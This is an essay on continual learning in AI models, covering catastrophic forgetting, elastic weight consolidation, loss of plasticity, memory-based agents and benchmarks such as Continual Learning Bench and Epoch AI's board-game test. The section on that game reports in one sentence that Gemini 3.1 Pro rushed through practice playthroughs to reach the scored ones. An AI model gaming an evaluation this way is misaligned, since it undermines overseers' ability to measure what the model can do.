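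Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, compared the two approaches in FLUX, a small game they defined in plain language. They turned the rules into a simulator and trained agents in it, with direct access to the game's state. These agents won about 79% of their games, while language models working from text won 11%. The language models made illegal moves and lost track of the state. The gap doesn't show that language models are unable to model the game, because they had neither the agents' practice nor their exact record of the state.

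GPT-6 Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 is evidence to the contrary. It in effect built its own f for each game, using its notes and, when it could run code, prediction programs it wrote. But it built f in writing and code, and the games had fixed rules. A robot in a busy kitchen would need to predict much messier events quickly.

LeCun's broadest claim, that a system trained only on text can't predict anything beyond text, is hard to reconcile with Othello-GPT, which learned to represent the board from the names of squares. Alaswad and colleagues make a more careful argument. They accept that language models represent some facts about the world, but point out that nothing in next-token training forces those representations to be consistent or to update correctly after an action. The orbit experiments support this point. They add that descriptions are ambiguous. A list of Othello moves determines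 the board exactly, but "she put the glass down" fits many different scenes, including some where the glass is about to fall off the table.

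## Why a deployed model does not learn, and why that counts as a gap

The third claim in the "proto-AGI" description is about what happens to a model's weights after release, whereas the dispute over world models is about what training puts into them. Hardly anyone disputes that the weights normally stay the same after release. People disagree about how much that matters, and about whether developers are unable to let a released model keep learning or choose not to.

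### Learning on the job

In an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argued that this inability to learn matters a great deal. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post and draft essays with him. These short, language-only tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. Claude 4 Opus could tidy a transcript, but he still paid a person to do it because the person got better at it. His editors had noticed many small things about what he and his audience liked, and had adjusted their work without anyone designing a training program for them. In Patel's view, people are useful at work more because they build up context and learn from their failures than because of their raw intelligence.

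Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners. A pupil plays briefly, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong and gives these instructions to the next pupil, who has never touched a saxophone either. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. A model does improve within a session. After Patel had rewritten several of its bad paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions for the next ones, but it lost what it had picked up about his style when the session ended.

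The comparison fits some kinds of work better than others. A shop can write its refund rules on a page, but it is much harder to write down a sense of which moments in an interview will interest people. Patel treats programming as a partial exception because so much of it is already text.

In his 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel adds that the companies are wasting an opportunity. He estimates that 30–50% of their computing power goes to running models for users, and that this does little to improve the models, even though only real use shows what organisations need and which mistakes a model makes there. He also thinks learning on the job would be more valuable in a model than in a human worker, because copies of the model could pool what each had learned in a different job.

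Others doubt that the lack of learning is the main thing holding models back. In a reply to the 2025 essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that models fell short of what a human programmer could do in three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at acting independently. Three hours leaves little time for on-the-job learning, so its absence can't explain much of that shortfall. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, as writing that language models would have a "transformational impact" even if they never gained continual learning. In his *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he says he is less sceptical than Patel on many particular points.

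Later events support the doubters in at least one field. Alpöge and Claude went from an idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in six weeks, presumably without any change to Claude's weights. But Patel wanted a model to learn what one particular employer likes, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

### Sutton's view of intelligence

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award for it, has the more basic objection that learning is central to any mind, not a phase that ends before the mind starts work. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and he finds it odd that the field needs a special name for continual learning. He estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

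His main argument is the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent has learned is therefore only an approximation. One that worked last year or in another office may fail here, so the agent has to keep correcting it. More training before release doesn't remove the problem, because no training set can cover every situation the agent will meet.

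If this is right, a capable system needs some way to stay up to date, but its own weights don't necessarily have to change. A company can release a new model every few months, and a model can look up recent facts. The argument is strongest for knowledge that changes quickly or matters in only one place, because such knowledge is unlikely to reach a developer's next training set in time.

In July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. The Indian Express reports in *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet* that both had left Keen Technologies, another company pursuing AGI, because they wanted to rethink deep learning entirely. They want algorithms that learn in real time "without storing or replaying data". Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, roughly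 the power a human brain uses (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton argued in June that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs, and so can't make real discoveries. The claim about discoveries is hard to reconcile with the Riemann proof five months later, although Lean did much of the evaluating. The big world hypothesis doesn't depend on Sutton's argument about generative AI.

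### The zero in the AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities, and long-term memory storage was the only one in which both models scored zero. The questions resemble requests from a colleague, such as to name someone the model met yesterday, summarise the ending of a draft it read the day before, or format a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week. Long-term memory storage makes up 10% of the total score, with 4% for linking new pieces of information, 3% for remembering the gist and 3% for exact details.

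Developers usually make up for the missing storage with a very large context window, a kind of working memory. The paper calls this a "capability contortion", and it makes the model look more general than it is.

Two critics think the total score hides how serious the zero is. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the ten abilities as if strength in one could replace another. A model with full marks in nine abilities and none in storage would score 90%. He proposes a family of averages instead:

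AGIₚ = ( (1/n) · Σᵢ sᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score for ability i, n is the number of abilities, and p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores pull the result down more. For two abilities with scores of 100 and 25, the result is 62.5 when p is 1 and 40 when p is −1. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. The model with nine perfect scores and one zero would get a little under 40%.

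This does penalize a missing ability, but the exact figures are somewhat arbitrary. A true zero would make the result zero for every p of 0 or below, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, and the score depends partly on how tiny that number is. He also argued that 24% was closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. That comparison is weaker now, because Claude Opus 5 has since solved most of ARC-AGI-2, presumably with weights as fixed as GPT-5's.

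Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience, so the two failures shouldn't count equally. He offers example weights based mainly on research into human intelligence. The first two columns below show the original scores, each out of 10.

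| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Reynolds's example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |
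| Total | 27 | 57 | 100% |

Reynolds's weights work against his own point because they reduce storage from 10% to 7% and would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. His other proposal, to teach a model some new items, close the session, and test it again after a delay without outside help, addresses the problem better.

Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They warn that a model with a total of 90% and a zero for storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Nobody in this exchange disputes the zero, but it applies to models from 2023 and 2025. A newer product that saves notes might answer some of the questions, such as one about yesterday's shopping list. People disagree about whether that should count as memory.

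### How learning one thing damages another

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. A model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. The model takes two numbers, a and b, and computes

y = w₁·a + w₂·b

In task A, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 1. In task B, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 3. Suppose the model has already learned task A and has the weights (1, 0). It answers 1 on task A, which is correct, but it also answers 1 on task B, which is too low by 2. An engineer now trains it on task B alone, with the loss

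L_B = ½ · (w₁ + w₂ − 3)²

The slope of this loss with respect to each weight is w₁ + w₂ − 3, which is −2 at the start, so gradient descent raises both weights equally. With a learning rate of 0.25, the first step takes them to (1.5, 0.5), the second to (1.75, 0.75), and later steps bring them closer to (2, 1). The model then outputs 3 on task B, but its output on task A has changed to 2.

The model had enough capacity for both tasks, because the weights (1, 2) solve them both. Training didn't find those weights because L_B contains no information about task A. Both tasks use w₁, and raising w₁ lowers L_B as much as raising w₂ does.

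Alternating between the tasks would have worked, since (1, 2) is the only pair of weights that brings both losses to zero. Pretraining avoids much of the problem by mixing texts on many subjects. But after release, new information arrives in whatever order users supply it. To keep mixing, developers have to store old examples and train on them again. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) points out that the amount to store and replay grows with the number of tasks.

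Transformer reports that forgetting remains a problem in modern language models more than 35 years after researchers first saw it in tiny networks, and that some evidence suggests larger language models forget more. A frontier model has far more weights than those networks and may have room for a new fact without disturbing what it has already learned, but size alone doesn't direct training towards the harmless changes.

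### Protecting the weights that matter

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, proposed a way to preserve old skills without keeping the old data. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how important each weight was to the old task and makes the important ones harder to change. While the network learns task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)²

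Here θᵢ is weight i, and θ*_A,i is the value that weight had after task A. Fᵢ measures how important the weight is to task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and it grows faster for weights with a larger Fᵢ.

Close to a solution, Fᵢ equals the second derivative of the old task's loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weight moves. In the example, task A's loss is ½(w₁ − 1)². Its second derivative is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, because w₂ has no effect on task A. The new loss is therefore

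L = ½ · (w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (λ/2) · (w₁ − 1)²

Neither term can be negative, so for any positive λ the minimum is where both are zero, at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. A simpler method that penalized changes to both weights equally would fail, as the last row below shows for λ = 1.

| Training | Final weights | Answer on A (should be 1) | Answer on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
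| Then task B, no protection | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Then task B, elastic weight consolidation | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Then task B, equal springs | (1.67, 0.67) | 1.67 | 2.33 |

The example is unusually favourable, because task A depends on only one weight. Suppose instead that task A had the input (1, 1) and the right answer 1, while task B had the input (1, 0) and the right answer 2. Task A would then depend only on the sum of the weights, so one could rise if the other fell by the same amount. Starting from (1, 0), the model could solve both tasks by moving to (2, −1). But the method pulls each weight back towards its old value separately, without accounting for such combinations. With λ = 1, it stops at (1.5, 0), where the model wrongly answers 1.5 on both tasks. Such combinations are probably very common in a network with billions of weights.

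Elastic weight consolidation worked in small networks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of tasks, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a different fixed way. Ordinary training on a new task made the network worse at the earlier ones, and holding every weight equally strongly near its old value left too little freedom to learn the new task. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned many tasks in a row and its error rate grew only modestly.

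A harder test used sets of ten Atari games. An agent could earn up to one point per game, with a full point for playing at human level. Agents with ordinary training never reached a total of one point across all ten games, because they forgot each game as they learned the next. Protected agents learned to play several, but they also had other help, including a module that recognised the current game, a few weights reserved for each game and a store of recent experience to replay. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), a review of the field, calls the method promising but says that questions about its theory and wider use remain open. Conversations with users would be a harder test still, because they aren't divided into separate tasks with long practice on each.

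### Networks that become harder to teach

Even if a network kept all its old skills, it might gradually become worse at learning new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reinforcement learning problems. Standard deep networks got worse at learning with each further series of tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. This happened with many variations of the network and the learning algorithm.

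One possible cause is that some units in the network stop responding to their inputs. Many networks use units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If training pushes z well below zero for every input, the unit always outputs 0. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the output, so the slope of the loss with respect to those weights is zero and gradient descent doesn't change them. A new network starts with random weights and a good variety of active units, but one that has trained for a long time may have fewer.

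Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a step to the usual training method. It tracks how much each unit contributes and periodically replaces a few of the least useful units with new ones that have random incoming weights. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so the replacement doesn't immediately add noise to the output. The algorithm also protects new units from replacement for a while, so they have time to become useful. Networks trained this way stayed able to learn.

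According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The 2024 experiments don't establish that, because they tested whether networks could learn new tasks, not whether they retained old ones. The two-weight model forgot task A while it was still able to learn task B, so preserving plasticity isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Replacing units that seem useless could also erase a skill that the network hasn't needed lately.

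Loss of plasticity is also a less pressing problem for today's developers, because they can train each new model from scratch or go back to an earlier copy. Doing either with an agent that had learned continuously for years would erase experience it had gained.

### Fast and slow memory in the brain

People forget too, but learning a new colleague's name doesn't normally erase the others' names. An influential explanation, the theory of complementary learning systems, is that the brain divides learning between two regions. The hippocampus stores each new experience quickly, in a pattern that overlaps little with other memories. The neocortex learns slowly from many experiences and represents what they have in common. The hippocampus is thought to train the neocortex during sleep and other quiet periods by replaying recent experiences among older ones, as *Theta mediated dynamics of human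 hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation* describes.

*A complementary systems account of word learning* explains why the slow part needs this mixture. A network that generalises well does so by gradually changing shared weights, and it can absorb something new only over many repetitions, with familiar examples in between. In the earlier example, a fast memory would record that (1, 1) should give 3 without changing the slow network's weights. It could then replay that record alongside (1, 0) until those weights reached (1, 2).

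On this account, a language model has something like a neocortex but no hippocampus. A database of saved notes performs part of the hippocampus's role, because it stores new information at once and keeps it separate, but nothing normally moves the notes into the model's weights.

The biology is less settled than this comparison suggests. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* cites studies in which people learned general patterns within minutes, much faster than a slow-learning neocortex should allow. The hippocampus may therefore learn general patterns as well as store individual experiences. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* accepts that the hippocampus can store a memory after a single experience, and that damage to it affects recent memories more than old ones. But it argues that there isn't enough evidence for two systems that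 differ in speed or stability.

Elastic weight consolidation was inspired by a different finding. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its brain cells grow stronger and stay that way for months while it learns other things. If researchers erase just those connections, the mouse loses the skill. The brain may well use both replay and this protection of existing connections, but Oak Lab is betting that an artificial system can learn without replaying data.

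### Why developers keep the weights fixed

Developers would have good reasons to be cautious about letting a deployed model learn even if networks never forgot anything. A popular model serves millions of people from the same weights, so anything it learned from one user would affect all the others. Transformer notes that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning users could eventually make it forget its original training. Patel's idea of pooling lessons across copies has the same drawback, because a false lesson would spread as easily as a useful one.

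Privacy is another reason. Suppose a lawyer corrects a model's summary of an unannounced merger. If the model learned from the correction, someone at a rival firm might later get the details out of it with the right question. A company couldn't easily delete those details or restrict who can read them, as it could with a note in a database, because training would have spread them across billions of weights.

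Users also want different things. One office writes the day before the month and another does the opposite, so a shared model can't just adopt the most recent user's format. Giving each customer a separate model would solve this and reduce the privacy risk, but it would be expensive. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a million copies would need two million terabytes. The company would also lose the savings from processing many people's requests together on the same weights. Developers can reduce these costs by training a small set of extra weights for each customer and leaving the main model unchanged.

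Finally, safety test results apply only to the weights that were tested. If a developer spent weeks checking whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and the model then learned from users every day, the results would soon be out of date. Developers could run automatic tests after each update, but these are better at catching known problems than new ones. Fixed weights also make faults easier to investigate, because engineers can rerun the same model on the same input.

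### What is impossible and what is only unavailable

Some of what Patel wanted in 2025 was probably already possible. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a set of examples), combined with a little reinforcement learning, would have solved Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had turned this into an easy feature. Developers can also mix old material with new to limit forgetting when they update a model. Whether they offer such services to every customer depends more on cost, demand and risk than on any scientific obstacle.

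Other parts of learning on the job are still hard. Greenblatt says that people are better at judging whether their own work went well and at learning a lot from each experience. Self-judgement is especially difficult for a model because training will exploit any mistake in it. As for learning from experience, an editor may change their approach after one remark from the boss, while a model may need many examples. Greenblatt considers these differences of degree and says that models are improving at both. Patel saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into the current kind of model. The experiments with elastic weight consolidation and continual backpropagation don't show whether it can be done in a frontier model, because they used far smaller networks.

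If a company had its own private copy of a model, the consent of its staff and enough money to test every update, most of the concerns about privacy, cost and strangers corrupting the model would disappear. The company would still face the technical problem of turning months of scattered, sometimes contradictory feedback into better work without damaging what the model could already do. Solving that problem would not by itself make it wise to let the public change a shared model.

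Forecasts of when that will happen vary widely. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, call continual learning the most uncertain remaining gap. They think closing it will probably take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, but not a change as fundamental as the transformer. Khoja, who worked on the ten-ability test, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% on it by the end of 2028. One *AI 2027* writer gave the same odds and date for flexible learning after release, because he expected AI to speed up the research. Patel gave even odds by 2032 for a stricter goal, a model that learns any office job as easily and quickly as a person does. He expects companies to release a flawed early version well before then.

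## Learning from context and written notes instead of new weights

A model with fixed weights can still adapt to whatever is in its context window. If the harness puts the right text there at the right time, the model may behave as if it had learned. This also avoids catastrophic forgetting, because nothing overwrites the weights. It is less clear how much of what people learn at work a model can pick up this way.

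### How text can replace training

OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in-context learning in 2020, according to Transformer. Suppose a prompt contains six customer messages, labelled "blue" if they are about delivery and "red" if they are about price. A capable model will label a seventh message correctly, although the colours had no such meaning in its training text.

The model can do this because of a calculation called attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. Leaving out a scaling constant, the calculation for the token at position t is

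zₜ = Σₛ aₜₛ · vₛ, where aₜₛ = exp(qₜ · kₛ) / Σᵤ exp(qₜ · kᵤ)

Both sums run over every position up to t. The list of numbers vₛ holds the information available from token s, and aₜₛ is the share of it that token t receives. That share is large when qₜ, computed from token t, matches kₛ, computed from token s. Training fixes how the network computes q, k and v, but the shares depend on the text. When a seventh message is about a late parcel, the network can therefore use mostly the labels of earlier messages about delivery.

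A harness can fill the context window in several ways. In retrieval, which Meta researchers introduced for language models in 2020, a program searches a store of documents and copies the passages closest to the current question into the window. Compaction, which one of the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses used, shortens long histories. An agent can also write files to read later, either notes that record facts or skill files that record procedures, such as the steps for producing a monthly report.

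This approach is older than the current models. *CLIN* (2023) describes an agent that kept a written memory while its weights stayed fixed, and improved over repeated trials in a simulated science laboratory. When it repeated the same task, it scored 23 percentage points higher than Reflexion, an earlier agent that wrote reflections on its failures. CLIN's memory also raised its first-attempt scores by 4 points in new environments and by 13 points on new tasks.

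Notes are most clearly useful for facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning. *Magnolia* (2026) tested a chemistry agent on four tasks from its own project, using DeepSeek v4.1-flash and Kimi K2.7. The researchers ran each task without memory, with the agent's full memory, and with the decisive facts pasted into the prompt. With the facts pasted in, the models passed the checks they had failed without memory, so they had lacked knowledge of the project rather than the ability to reason. The experiment was small, with as few as two runs per model in each condition. In one run, a model worked out a numbering convention without memory.

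### How a lesson can get lost

An agent can lose the lesson of a mistake at any of several steps before using it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that makes these steps easy to follow. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else.

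Suppose the agent reports an average electronics price of $4,999 and receives feedback that this is wrong. It first has to find the cause. It might attribute the error to the wrong table, or keep its first belief about the prices and change something else. Asawa and colleagues often saw models hold on to early, incorrect beliefs in this way, even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

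If the agent does find the cause, it has to write the lesson down accurately. If it wrote "prices are in cents" when only electronics prices are, it would get every later answer about books wrong. Leaving something out can do just as much harm, and GPT-6 Astra scored much lower in ARC Prize's games when it had only its visible notes.

Compaction may then remove the lesson, for example if the summary records that the agent has answered 12 questions but leaves out the detail about cents. OpenAI has added an experimental option to Codex, its coding agent, that lets Astra search earlier messages and tool outputs for details missing from its notes. But the agent still has to notice that a detail is missing and search for it.

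In a later session, the harness has to retrieve the note. If it fetches only the ten closest notes and this one ranks eleventh, the agent never sees it. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) argues that written memory moves the conflict between old and new learning to retrieval rather than removing it, because old and new experiences compete for limited space in the context window. Retrieval can also bring back too much. The newsletter Pathways AI complains that Claude's memory feature routinely adds irrelevant remarks, such as how a question about fruit flies relates to the user's job search.

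A model may not apply the right note even when it is in its context, much as GPT-4o broke a rhyme scheme that it had just explained. A note can also go out of date. Halfway through the 40 questions, a migration renames tables and changes the format of some columns. If the migration had converted the electronics prices to dollars, an agent that followed its old note would divide by 100, get the wrong answer, and do worse than it would have with no note.

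### Six months of work in a context window

If lessons get lost when an agent selects and summarises them, one solution is to keep everything. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, comes close to proposing this. Transformer quotes him as writing that developers only need to keep scaling their systems to get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". But Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the missing ability is a major obstacle.

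Two people at Anthropic have also been optimistic about continual learning. In August 2025, Amodei said there was some evidence that it was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Douglas went further and forecast a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither remark was specifically about long contexts, so both are weak support for the view that long contexts will be the solution.

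A rough calculation shows how much text would be involved. Six months of work is about 130 days. Someone who took in 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, roughly the speed of ordinary reading, would take in

130 × 8 × 60 × 250 = 15.6 million words

At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 21 million tokens. The largest context windows in commercial models hold one to two million tokens, or about 5% to 10% of that. Nobody reads for eight hours every day, and most of what an employee reads doesn't matter later. But the estimate leaves out everything they see and do, and they can't always tell in advance which details will matter.

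Making the window 21 times longer would require much more computation. In the standard form of attention, the network compares each token with itself and every earlier one, so n tokens require n(n + 1)/2 comparisons in each attention calculation. A million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons, and 21 million require about 220 trillion, or 441 times as many. The rest of the network's computation grows only in proportion to the length, but at such lengths the comparisons can make up most of the total. Some models reduce the computation by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones, but they may skip one that matters.

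Resending the same history also increases the cost. Suppose each of the 40 database questions adds 5,000 tokens and the harness sends the whole history with every question. The final history is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has received 4.1 million tokens in total. Providers can store part of the calculation and charge less for text they have already processed, which reduces this cost but doesn't remove it.

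A longer history doesn't always help either. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on a long board game. It compares models that compacted their history at 250,000 tokens with the same models using about 90% of their full windows, which for most of them hold a million tokens. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better with the shorter history, Claude Opus 5 scored 4.3 points better and Opus 4.8 scored 3.4 points better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same with either, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse with the shorter one.

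Pathways AI raises a different objection, that some of what experts know can't be put into text. Even careful, structured interviews usually miss most of this tacit knowledge. A longer context window doesn't help with a skill nobody can write down, unless the model can infer it from examples of the expert's work. Patel's podcast editors may rely on this kind of knowledge.

### Why a high score may not show learning

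A model can do well on a task without learning from experience, because it may already have the skills it needs. In the database task, an agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of that budget it saves. Suppose a strong model uses six queries on every question. It saves 60% of the budget each time, but it hasn't improved with practice. A weaker model that goes from 12 queries to nine has learned something, although its final score is only 40%.

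A rising score isn't proof of learning either, because the later questions may be easier. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice on the same questions. In the stateful run it keeps its experience, and in the stateless run it starts afresh every time. Their normalised gain is

ĝ = (r_stateful − r_stateless) / (r_max − r_stateless)

where each r on the right is an average reward and r_max is the highest average reward possible. If a system saves 20% of its queries without experience and 60% with it, and the maximum is 100%, its gain is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 50%. The strong model in the example above would have a gain of zero.

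The division corrects for how much room a system has to improve, but it can't fully separate learning from general ability, because a better reasoner may find more useful lessons in the same experience. The measure does prevent a system from getting credit for skills it already had.

### Continual Learning Bench

The database questions are one of six tasks in Continual Learning Bench. The others involve fixing faults in a shared codebase, mapping radio transmitters, estimating patient survival, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Each contains a pattern that a system can discover only through experience. In the radio task, for example, some transmitters fall silent for long periods, so a system can keep them on its map only if it remembers earlier scans. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience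 should help.

The simplest method, full history, keeps every earlier message in the context until the window is full. In the notepad method, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE updates a "playbook" after each problem. Claude Code and Codex are commercial agents that compact their histories. The table gives the gains in the paper and in the November 2026 copy of the leaderboard on *Continual Learning Bench* by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the test.

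| Method and model | Gain, paper | Gain, leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
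| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. It improved mainly at forecasting sales and mapping transmitters, and gained little in poker, the codebase or the survival estimates. No system found the pattern in the survival data, apparently because of misleading correlations.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. When compared on the same model, the full history did beat ACE on GPT-5.4 and the notepad on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. But it practically tied with Mem0 on GPT-5.4, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad had the higher gain, 9.4% against 6.2%. Both of these differences are within the margin of error. A safer conclusion is that none of the memory systems clearly improved on keeping the full history. Each task has between 12 and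 120 problems, so keeping everything is still practical. Over months of work the full history wouldn't fit, and an agent would have to rely on selecting and summarizing, which did not clearly do better here.

The researchers also measured how well systems reused old knowledge separately from how well they adapted to new conditions. For reuse, they measured gain on the first problem after conditions changed, when only knowledge from before the change could help. For adaptation, they measured gain on the problems that followed. ACE and the full-history version of GPT-5.4 had almost no gain on those first problems. They had learned from repeated exposure to one set of conditions, but little of it carried over to the next. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad carried knowledge over best but adapted less well to new information.

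None of the 12 systems on the November leaderboard uses a model newer than Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. Snorkel AI is still working on human baselines for some of the tasks, so nobody yet knows how close a person would come to 100%.

### AgentCL and the choice of tasks

A test can miss learning if its tasks have too little in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and language reasoning. In the controlled sequences, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In the naive sequences, earlier work isn't guaranteed to be useful. The paper measures success by transfer gain, which is how much earlier experience improves later results.

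The controlled sequences showed more clearly how memory designs differ in picking up new knowledge. In the naive sequences, and on tasks held out from the agents' earlier experience, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made results worse. To study how memory design affects learning, Shu and colleagues built MemProbe, a method that stores past interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out unreliable experiences. They conclude that agents need better memory designs.

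*ContinualSkillBench* arranged 100 connected tasks in each of five fields and found that working through them in order generally helped, though the gains varied widely between models and fields. An agent that improves in such a carefully arranged sequence may gain much less from the miscellaneous tasks of an ordinary office. But a flat result on unrelated tasks is weak evidence that an agent can't learn, because the tasks may have offered little to learn.

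### Replaying a board game

Replaying the same game avoids both problems, because almost everything a player learns could be useful next time. Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness, partly because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies. The introductory segment has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map. They could take notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count.

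Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that, in the results at launch on 1 July, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below an experienced human player's 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher, a pattern that measuring gains is meant to reveal.

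The models kept pursuing objectives without first dealing with nearby threats. In this game, damage ("fatigue") removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and can play about 15 rounds a day. A player choosing at random loses 3.5 per round and lasts about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 per round and lasted fewer than eight rounds, often because of this mistake.

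The models also experimented too little. Players can choose from 32 broad types of deck, and the best may yield twice as many objectives as the worst, yet each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. Gemini 3.1 Pro wasted practice playthroughs 21 to 24 by ending them as quickly as it could to get to the ones that counted.

To test whether bad notes were the main problem, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. The models therefore struggled to use good advice as well as to discover it.

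Epoch AI has since introduced a more direct measure of learning:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best score in a run of only two

In the shorter run, the model must score as well as it can immediately. A few models had scores near or below zero in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained two to three. Opus 5.5's improvement was substantial and happened without any change to the weights. More capable models also took better notes. Anthropic had similarly reported at the launch of Fable 5 that file-based memory improved the model's play in another card game, Slay the Spire, three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

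It isn't clear how far this learning goes. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 playthroughs, but found so little benefit over ten that it stopped the longer runs in September. People can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game, so these models apparently stopped improving well before a dedicated player would. But the longer runs ended just as the newest models were arriving, and those models might make better use of the extra practice.

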